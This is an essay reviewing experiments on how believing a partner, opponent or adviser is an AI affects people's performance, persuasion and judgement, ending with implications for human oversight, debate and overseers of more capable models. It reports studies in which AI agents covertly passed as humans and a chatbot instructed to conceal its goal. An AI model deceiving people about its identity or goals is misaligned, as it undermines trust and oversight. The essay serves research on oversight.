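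In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) found that teams did much worse when told that one member was an AI. Teams of three flew a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member steered left and right, another up and down, and the third controlled the speed. Each saw only part of the view. In ten teams, all three members were participants. In twelve others, the speed pilot was "Alice", whom a video introduced as a state-of-the-art AI that could talk with them. Alice was actually an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

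The all-human teams flew through more rings than the teams with Alice, the supposed AI. The difference was clear on the smaller rings but not on the largest, easiest ones. Participants at first rated Alice as less helpful than human speed pilots and a weaker leader, but these differences had disappeared by the third session, and trust in Alice had risen. Performance did not catch up as trust grew. The gap between the teams was statistically clear in the second and third sessions but not in the first.

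The two people steering pressed their controls more often when they flew with Alice, although Alice pressed hers about as often as human speed pilots did. Qin and colleagues think the pair disrupted the team's coordination by trying to make up for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings. Teams with Alice also talked less, but this can't be the main reason for their lower scores, since they did clearly worse even in trials where speaking was banned.

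However, the teams also differed in ways other than their beliefs. The human speed pilots were beginners, like their teammates, while Alice was an expert who had trained to behave consistently and used an ordinary monitor instead of a headset. If Alice flew faster or adapted less to her teammates, her teams might have needed more corrections regardless of what they believed about her. The all-human teams had also taken part in an earlier phase of the study.

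The loss of teams could also have affected the comparison. Qin and colleagues recruited 23 all-human teams but analysed only ten, leaving out eight because of technical problems and five because a member couldn't complete all three sessions. They lost only one of the 13 teams with Alice. An all-human team needed three participants to keep coming back, so those that finished may have been unusually committed. A better test would use the same expert in every team and tell a random selection of teams that she was an AI.

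### Replacing a teammate with a game program

Other experiments used real programs as teammates. In *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), 110 two-person teams played a Nintendo game in which they had one minute per round to collect ingredients for a recipe. Two teams shared each screen, and their characters could get in one another's way. For the last six of the twelve rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams.

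The AI was a better player than most people, collecting 7.5 ingredients per round on its own compared with 6.4 for the average person, according to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), an interview with Bruce Kogut. If a team collected as much as its two members would alone, replacing an average person with the AI would raise its total from 12.8 to 13.9, or about 9%. Instead, teams with an AI collected 8% less than unchanged teams in the first round after the switch. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last, but even then the teams with an AI weren't benefiting from having a stronger player.

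Part of the drop could come from participants knowing that a teammate was an AI. In surveys, 84% of participants preferred their human teammates, and Kogut says that having an AI on the team made the team less sociable, which reduced motivation, effort and trust. Similarly, participants in a study by Corgnet and colleagues worked less well in sequence with robots than with people.

Disliking the AI did not always make teams perform worse. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people at every skill level disliked working with the AI, but only teams of low to medium skill did significantly worse with it. The most skilled teams collected slightly more ingredients than before, according to Kogut.

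The AI's movements are at least as likely a cause. Players bumped into each other more often after the switch and were worse at anticipating one another. Two people can learn who goes where over six rounds, and the AI had not taken part in that practice. Players would have had to learn its habits even if they had thought a person controlled it. Having to learn its habits would also explain why the gap closed within six rounds, although people may have become used to the idea of an AI teammate in that time.

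A new human teammate would also disrupt a team's habits, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned new people to some teams as well. Kogut says one effect occurred only with the AI. When it joined a team, the all-human team on the same screen also did worse in the next round, and the two teams contributed equally to the drop in their combined results. The neighbouring team could see the AI but also had to avoid its character, so either the AI label or the character's movement could explain this effect. Telling some players that a person in another room was controlling the character would help to separate these explanations.

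Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) describes a University of Newcastle experiment with a game like Pong. Teams of two people did better than teams of a person and an AI, even though the researchers had matched the AI's skill to that of the human players. The human players seemed better at understanding their partners and adjusting to them. Players who are equally good on their own can therefore differ as teammates, which makes a fair comparison harder to design for teams than for tasks that people do alone.

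### Hints from a machine in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi depends on understanding a teammate's intentions. Players work together to stack cards of each suit in order, but they can see only their teammates' cards. They can give each other a few limited hints, so a player has to work out why a teammate chose a particular hint.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared an AI teammate that followed rules with one that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The researchers didn't tell participants which was which. Teams scored about equally well with either, but people generally had a negative view of the learned agent. Since people had the same information about both agents, the difference came from how the agents played. A team's results can therefore be a poor guide to how its human members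 feel about the AI.

People disliked that agent, but they liked some other learned agents. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people played four games with one AI and four with another, knowing them only as the "first bot" and "second bot". They gave some of the highest teamwork ratings to agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that discourages an AI from relying on private conventions that a new partner wouldn't understand. They preferred these agents to rule-based ones. People didn't always like agents that played well with unfamiliar AI partners, so developers can't rely on tests between AIs to find good teammates for people.

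The two experiments show that people's reactions to one AI teammate may be poor predictors of their reactions to another. Neither compared partners labelled as AI with partners labelled as human, so they can't show whether knowing that a partner is a machine makes people play Hanabi worse.

### AI teammates that nobody disclosed

The programs in these games couldn't discuss a plan or explain a confusing move. Language models can, and recent experiments have put them into teams without telling the other members. For *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people recruited online chatted by text for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others contained one or two AI agents. Each group did one of three tasks:

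- ranking items salvaged from a crash by their importance for surviving extreme cold
- deciding what a self-driving car should do when it must risk either its passenger or several pedestrians
- inventing the plot of a film

Participants also did the task alone before and after the chat, so the researchers could measure how much each person improved. They told the agents to be either supportive (encouraging others and building agreement) or contrarian (questioning assumptions and disagreeing). To pass as people, the agents wrote casually, made occasional small errors and waited irregular intervals between messages.

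Afterwards, participants were asked whether each teammate was human or AI, and could answer that they weren't sure. They identified 30.8% of the AI teammates as AI, but also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI, so they could barely tell the difference.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,572 such guesses by 786 people. Its main measure, d′ ("d-prime"), compares how often people correctly call an AI an AI with how often they wrongly call a human an AI. A d′ of zero means they can't tell the difference, while rates of 69% and 31% would give a d′ of about 1. The actual rates were 31.7% and 27.6%, which gave a d′ of 0.117 (interval −0.007 to 0.257), not clearly better than chance.

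In the same data, people judged a teammate to be an AI 462 times and were right 217 times, or 47%. Since 44% of all the teammates they judged were AIs, a suspected teammate was only slightly more likely than average to be one. The two papers use the same tasks and types of group, and their samples may overlap, so the second may not independently confirm the first.

The chats contained useful clues, because a computer model could tell the AI agents from the people very accurately. But people relied on other signs, such as quick, fluent or scripted-sounding replies, which had little to do with who was an AI. When a team works by text, people's beliefs about whether a teammate is an AI may therefore depend mainly on what they have been told. This makes language models, like the chess engine Maia, well suited to experiments on the label effect.

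People rarely recognised the AI agents, but the agents changed how the groups worked. Replacing one of three people with a contrarian agent lowered psychological safety (how safe people felt to speak up and take risks) by 0.67 standard deviations. It also lowered discussion quality by 0.86 standard deviations, as rated by researchers who didn't know which groups included an AI. A supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations but didn't clearly change psychological safety.

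A worse discussion did not always lead to worse decisions. On the survival task, people who worked with one other person and a contrarian agent improved their own rankings about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. The agent's objections may have made them reconsider their first answers. People who were the only human in a group with two supportive agents also improved more than people in all-human groups on this task, by 0.62 standard deviations. In the other two tasks, the agents had no clear effect on individual performance.

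These are opponent effects because nobody in any group knew that AI agents might be present, so the groups differed only in how their members behaved. Some people suspected an AI, which could have influenced them, but the main results for psychological safety and discussion quality stayed the same when Yan, Han and colleagues accounted for how well each person had identified the AI teammates. The contrarian agents' effects may also have little to do with their being machines. A person who kept disagreeing might have made the group just as uncomfortable, but the experiment did not include one for comparison.

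Disclosing that the agents were AI might have weakened their influence, but an earlier experiment suggests that disclosure wouldn't have eliminated it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), participants knew that their assistant was an AI, and 77% disagreed that it was part of their team. They trusted it less when it was unhelpful, but even then they adopted some of its words and focused on the parts of the task it mentioned.

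People can also benefit from AI when they know they are using it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which individuals working with generative AI did about as well as small teams without it. They knew they were using AI, and it did much more for them than a game program could. A slight loss in coordination with a game program is therefore a poor guide to how people will do with current AI systems, which can contribute ideas and respond to objections.

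### Does believing in an AI helper improve performance?

An AI label might also improve performance through a placebo effect, if people concentrate harder or feel more confident when they think an AI is helping them. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested this with word puzzles in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, in experiments with 369 and 100 people. Those who believed an AI was adapting the puzzles to them expected to do better, and still thought afterwards that it had helped. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but that could be because good puzzle solvers expect to do well.

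The best-known evidence that believing an AI is helping improves performance comes from *AI enhances our performance* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023). The 64 participants had to say which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Each did this 200 times while the screen showed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress level, and 200 times while it showed that the AI was off. There was no AI, and the pace varied at random throughout.

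| | AI supposedly on | AI supposedly off |
|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 604 ms | 611 ms |
| Correct answers | 90.07% | 89.35% |
| People's own estimate of correct answers, out of 200 | 142 | 130 |

People thought the AI added about 13 correct answers in 200, but the actual difference was between one and two. They also answered 7 milliseconds faster with the supposed AI. Practice sped them up more, by 23 milliseconds from the first half of the experiment to the second.

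The effect is small and less certain than it looks. The difference in response time was 0.12 standard deviations, and the analysis included 58 people. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of each person's two averages would give a t-statistic of about 0.9, which could easily be due to chance. Kloft and colleagues found a clearer effect by analysing more than 22,000 responses. But they assumed in their model that the supposed AI changed everyone's speed by the same amount, which can overstate the certainty of an average effect.

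Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the change in response time did not depend on whether they had. If belief caused the improvement, those who believed should have improved more. However, the researchers asked only after revealing the deception, and some people may have been reluctant to admit that it had fooled them.

High expectations of AI were easier to demonstrate. Kloft and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse, but this half also expected to do better with it. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* says that an online replication "produced similar results", but participants in the replication only read the negative description and predicted how they would do, without doing the task. Most still expected the AI to help in some way,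 although those who had to prove that they understood the description no longer expected to get more answers correct.

A more recent experiment did measure performance and found no improvement. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 people click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. The researchers told them it was a normal mouse in one part of the experiment, a mouse with predictive AI in another, and one guided by an AI that read body signals in a third. Asked to predict how they would do with each version compared with the others, on a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), participants gave an average of 3.6 for the normal mouse and about 5.6 for each supposed AI mouse. Their speed and accuracy stayed almost the same. They made errors on 9.0% of clicks with the normal mouse, and on 8.2% and 9.0% with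 the supposed AI mice.

In interviews, some people described the mouse that supposedly had predictive AI as smoother or faster, and none suspected deception. The description therefore changed how the mouse seemed to them but not how well they used it. However, von Felten and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could easily have missed one as small as 0.12. Their result makes a large placebo effect unlikely in this kind of task but doesn't rule out the tiny one that Kloft and colleagues reported.

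None of these experiments included a supposed human helper, so any benefit might come from expecting help of any kind. A false belief in an AI's help can also affect how much risk people take, which speed and accuracy don't measure. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* reports that people with high expectations of a sham enhancement technology made riskier decisions. The sham couldn't improve their odds, so if they took extra risks because they thought it would, they were deciding worse.

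## Judging arguments and outputs known to come from an AI

When people judge claims, deciding worse means being less accurate. Knowing that an AI made a claim can lead people to accept it when it is false or reject it when it is true.

An AI label that makes people more sceptical of everything leads them to accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones, so its effect on accuracy depends on how often the claims are true. Suppose people accept 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones when they think a person made them, but 70% and 30% when they think an AI did. If half of the claims are true, people judge 70% of them correctly under either label. If 90% are true, their accuracy is 78% with the human label and 70% with the AI label. Most persuasion experiments record only how far people move towards the AI's position, which doesn't show whether they judged well.

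### Guessing that a debate opponent is an AI

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question online for ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Participants argued an assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after, then guessed whether their opponent had been a human or an AI. Among those who guessed an AI, the odds of agreeing more with the opponent after the debate were 37% higher than among those who guessed a human (interval 3% to 83%).

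This could mean that people defer to an AI, but the experimenters randomly assigned only the opponent. Participants formed their belief about whether it was an AI during the debate, from the same arguments that were meant to persuade them. As Salvi and colleagues point out, someone who found the arguments unusually good might have concluded that an AI wrote them, so the persuasion may have come first. They also suggest that the belief may have come first, because people may find it easier to concede to a machine. An opponent's factual style could also have caused both the belief and the persuasion. As with suspected cheating in online chess, randomly assigning how the opponent is described would help separate these explanations.

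Participants' beliefs about whether they had faced a person or an AI explain little of GPT-4's success. When GPT-4 had personal details such as a participant's age and politics, the odds of greater agreement were 81% higher than in debates between people, and still 70% higher after adjustment for those beliefs. Whether the personal details made the difference is less certain. In *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the gap between GPT-4 with and without them is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

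*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to conclude that models and humans differ in persuasiveness overall. Newer systems, however, have a clear advantage in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. Coaching elite debaters didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI to a human's writing speed and volume did. The advantage therefore seems to be an opponent effect caused by how much the AI can write.

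### Randomly assigned labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. A language model wrote every message, but some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

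In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Whether the label said AI or human made little difference to this effect and didn't clearly change how accurate people thought the message was. Disbelief can't explain this, since 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Older participants, however, reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether an AI label helps people notice false claims.

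When a chatbot argues against a false belief, people who move towards its position become more accurate. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or another claim that most experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief, and the instructions described GPT-4o as either an AI or an "expert", which implied a person. People's confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no clear difference between the labels.

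Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 to 1 favouring a model in which neither the label nor the chatbot's conversational style mattered. This is weaker evidence about the label than it seems, because the simpler model leaves out six terms (the label, the style, and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief). If each term contributed equally, the odds would be about 9 to 1 per term. The "expert" label was also ambiguous. Afterwards, only 45% of those who read it clearly described the expert as human, and 21% suspected an AI.

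Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories and found that the label made a substantial difference. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people knew the chatbot was an AI, but by about 13 when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a student. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because people might feel less judged by a machine and so back down more easily. Instead, participants rated the supposed AI as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom. They made the second kind of error, giving less weight to sound corrections because an AI made them.

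The size of this effect is uncertain because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, roughly a third of the human-label group by a calculation from the reported statistics. People who believe a false description may be easier to persuade, and the study didn't exclude similar sceptics from the AI group. If the excluded people were added back and none had changed their minds, the average drop with the human label would be about 9 points, much closer to the 7 with the AI label. The excluded people resembled the rest in initial beliefs, age and education, but this doesn't show that they were equally persuadable.

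Disclosure laws usually add an AI label where there was no label before, rather than replacing a false human one. A week before the AI Act's disclosure rule took effect on 2 August 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a prominent label of this kind on 1,500 UK adults in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Their chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, moved opinion by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

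The table gives the effect of an AI label on how far people moved towards the chatbot's or message's position, in points out of 100 after statistical adjustment. Negative numbers mean the label made the AI less persuasive.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human label | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 |
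| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label | 0.1 | −2.0 to 2.1 (90% interval) |
| Ballot and colleagues | Human label | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 |

Adding an AI label to unlabelled content seems to change persuasion by about 2 points at most, or by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. However, 98–99% of their participants recognised the chatbot as an AI with or without the label, so the label gave them little new information. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would have reacted the same way to a person.

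Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do had a much larger effect. A third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. This group's opinion moved by only 6.3 points. As in Ferraz and Houf's auction, the content of the description mattered more than the word "AI".

However, people who discounted the campaign's arguments because of the disclosure may have judged worse if those arguments were sound. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that, in an experiment on political and economic misconceptions, people who read that the chatbot was biased found it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive. Such a warning protects people from a misleading chatbot but can also keep an accurate one from correcting their misconceptions.

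### Noticing bad arguments

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how well people judge arguments. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles, on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as claiming that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each participant saw the same kind of author label on every comment, but people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

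| Label on every comment | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84 and received similar ratings under every label. People who thought an AI was the author rated sound comments about 1.3 points higher than fallacious ones, while those who thought a human was the author rated them only about 0.5 points higher. People therefore distinguished sound from fallacious comments better under the AI label than under the human label, and the AI label didn't make them reject good arguments. People who saw either of the labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

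Labeling a fallacy as human-written raised its rating by almost a full point compared with no label. This is surprising because most people presumably assume that a person wrote an ordinary news comment. Repeating "written by human" above every comment may have led participants to treat human authorship as a mark of quality. Ratings with the AI label were close to those with no label, as in the persuasion experiments.

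### Human judges of AI debates

When an AI knows much more than the person checking its work, the person may not be able to tell whether a convincing argument is true. Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a remedy in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

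Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and the judges could question them over three rounds.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar scientific and technological topics. About half of their judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. They then judged a more specific claim, such as whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flights. The five experiments had 507 participants, who each judged one case.

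| Experiment | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Accuracy rose after debate in both experiments but not after hearing from a single adviser. The 16-point gain in the newer experiment is uncertain because the sample appears to have been small. The reported percentages fit about 92 people judging debates and 80 hearing from an adviser. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% therefore has a confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, so it isn't clearly better than guessing between the two answers. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could also be due to chance. Part of the gain may reflect the debate group's low starting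 accuracy.

Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judges' votes. When groups voted after reading a debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing to what individuals had gained from reading it.

Rahman and colleagues also report how often people made each kind of error with a single adviser. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 51% of the sessions in which the adviser argued against it. Judges who started with the wrong answer kept it in 25% of the sessions in which the adviser argued for the right one. Across all sessions, good advice raised accuracy from about 62% to 84%, and bad advice lowered it from about 61% to 37%. The adviser evidently influenced people, but they had trouble telling when it was right.

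The comparison also depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half of the time. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, they would match debate's 70.1% accuracy once the adviser was right about 70% of the time, and do better above that. Debate is therefore most useful when a single adviser is often wrong or has a reason to mislead.

Carro and colleagues varied the method and the judges' initial beliefs, and Rahman and colleagues did much the same, but neither experiment varied what judges believed about the debaters. The results therefore can't show whether people judge an AI debate worse than they would judge the same arguments from human debaters. The effect of the AI label may be smaller in debate than in consultancy, because general trust or distrust of AI can make a judge accept or reject a single adviser's claim but doesn't favour either side when both debaters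 are AIs. That trust or distrust could still affect how carefully the judge reads.

### Wrong advice and good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Researchers often call the opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, *algorithm aversion*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

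These radiologists never received the same wrong suggestions from a supposed colleague, so the drop measures the influence of the advice, not of the AI label. Gaube and colleagues did compare labels, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). People wrote all the advice in their experiment, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice clearly reduced accuracy under either label. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a tendency to follow advice from any source that seems competent.

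Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, support this with a larger experiment. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Young civilians switched 12.1% of the time with the AI label and 11.1% with the human label. Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched 6.5% of the time with the AI label and 6.1% with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant.

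The cadets paid more attention to how well tested the source was. They switched 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% when they read that these were still in progress. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets trusted AI more appropriately than civilians did, and suggest that military training may be the reason. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the civilians, who were barely doing better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, in 2022.

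Other conditions affect how often people follow a wrong suggestion, even if the label matters little on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort, and people who viewed AI more favourably also corrected fewer.

Forming an opinion before seeing the advice may help. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. The advice changed their judgement of whether the proportion was above 25% in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting an error in 29 and introducing one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560), but this understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 include cases in which the AI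 was right.

Warnings about AI error may take time to work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people classified samples of dark and light cells, with a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People without the AI misclassified 4% of these samples, compared with 35% of people's classifications with the AI and 32% when they had also read that it could make mistakes. The warning's benefit was clearer in a second phase, when the error rate was 24% without the warning and 15% with it. People who had worked unaided from the start misclassified 6%.

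Experiments have paid less attention to people who reject good advice, but the consequences can be just as serious. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. One possible cause is that people forgive errors by machines less than errors by humans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts who made errors at the same rate. A person who has seen an AI fail may ignore it later, when it is right.

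People's opinions of an adviser also poorly predict whether they will follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding what to give. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but donations from people who talked to a chatbot didn't differ from those of people who talked to a human or received no advice. Sham AI helpers similarly raised people's expectations more than their performance.

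### Blaming the wrong adviser

Someone who receives advice from several AI systems also has to work out which of them caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Each of 26 players used five aircraft to protect their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack, but the player made the final decision. Players could follow the damage during the game, but the result depended on the whole sequence of decisions, so it was hard to tell which decision had been wrong.

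The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players generally scored higher if they waited before sending aircraft to defend and then sent them gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. A player who had followed this advice and lost should usually have started to override it. Instead, players who kept the same defensive strategy after a bad game often delayed their attack in the next one, against the attack adviser's recommendation to attack early.

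Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser, but they inferred it from what players changed, which could have other explanations. Both tasks drew on the same five aircraft, so a player might delay the attack to keep some in reserve for defence, without thinking that the attack adviser had made a mistake. Some players did change the right thing, their overall strategy, after bad games. Those who had defended as the defence adviser recommended made this change more often than the most cautious players did.

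There is also no evidence that knowing the advisers were AIs caused the mistake. Every player knew this, and two human advisers who gave the same recommendations could have confused players just as much. The difficulty comes from delayed results and decisions that affect each other, so it would probably remain even if people judged each piece of AI advice without bias.

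## What the findings mean for human oversight

Overseers do at least two jobs. Adjudicators decide whether a claim or output is right, for example when they judge a debate or review code that an AI system wrote. Other overseers have to counter an AI system while it acts, for example when they defend a network against an AI attacker, try to make a system misbehave before its release (adversarial testing), or fly against an AI in an air combat trial.

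Adjudicators can usually take their time over an AI's output, which doesn't change while they read it. Their errors are accepting false claims or rejecting true ones. People countering an AI have to keep making decisions while it responds to them, and they can also give up too early, persist too long or become predictable. Knowing that they're dealing with an AI could therefore worsen people's decisions in one job without affecting them in the other.

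### Which evidence applies to which job

The most useful evidence for adjudicators comes from experiments that vary the stated source of advice or an argument and check people's judgements against a known answer. These experiments give little reason to think that an AI label makes people defer much more. Experiments on sharing and cooperation are less relevant because an adjudicator normally has nothing to divide with the AI.

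Contests are closer to countering an AI. The chess and Go matches show that experts can learn a particular program's weaknesses, and the auction shows that a label can change how hard people compete when they are ahead. But players in a game know the rules, what the opponent wants and when the contest has started. A security team may know none of this. It may not even know that it faces an AI, because criminals have no reason to disclose it.

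In both jobs, the system may be more capable than the overseer. Matched comparisons exclude this situation by design. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Confirmation bias*, with 192 people recruited online and an OpenAI model from 2023. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They then questioned the model, knowing it was usually but not always right, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%.

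The reported figures imply that people were right on about 82% of the 576 questions the model answered correctly and 38% of the 192 it answered incorrectly. They got 72 questions right that the model had got wrong, but got about 100 wrong that it had got right. If these rates held, checking the model's answers would be more accurate than accepting them only if the model was right less than about 68% of the time.

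In a second experiment, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed the model alone. They concluded that those people probably benefited from knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. These experiments show how hard it is to oversee a more knowledgeable system, but everyone in them knew they were dealing with an AI, so we can't tell from the results whether that knowledge affected their decisions.

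Laboratory participants also have little to lose and no duty to be vigilant. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this exaggerates automation bias. The four studies in the survey that found no automation bias all gave experts a task from their own field, as did three that found only weak evidence of it. Several studies that found stronger evidence used online workers with no stake in the task. However, the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise does not always prevent automation bias.

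Offering people money may not affect them the way responsibility does. Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus, and this had no clear effect on accuracy. But participants could earn the bonus only if an AI that imitated their questioning improved by at least ten percentage points, and nobody earned it. The experiment can't show how people behave when they will have to answer for a mistake.

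Real oversight may also be harder because errors can be rarer. A quarter of the model's answers in this experiment were wrong, whereas someone overseeing a good system may go days without seeing an error. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Most of the label experiments also present people with a specific claim or suggestion, so they can't measure how often overseers miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (*errors of omission*).

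There is little evidence from real workplaces to settle these questions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

### Should overseers know that they face an AI?

There is only weak evidence that hiding an AI's identity would make adjudicators defer to it less or be slower to give up. People followed wrong advice about as often when they thought it came from a human as when they thought it came from an AI, and they were better at telling sound arguments from fallacious ones when they thought an AI had written them. Passing off AI output as human work could therefore make an adjudicator less careful.

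Hiding that a counterpart is an AI makes more sense when people are working against it, because they may stop trying if they know. Kasparov's early resignation fits this, as do the auction bidders who pushed less against an "optimal" machine. But Kasparov may have resigned for other reasons, and people counting letters beside a fast robot kept working almost as hard. Secrecy is also often impractical. Testers have to know what they are testing, and an attacker that tries thousands of passwords in a minute is obviously automated.

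The main argument for disclosure is that people and machines make different mistakes. A lawyer who knows that an AI drafted a document can check that every case it cites exists, which they might not bother to do with a trusted colleague's work. A Go player who didn't know the opponent was a program would have no reason to try the ring attack that beats KataGo. In both examples, disclosure helps only because the person also knows something about how such systems fail.

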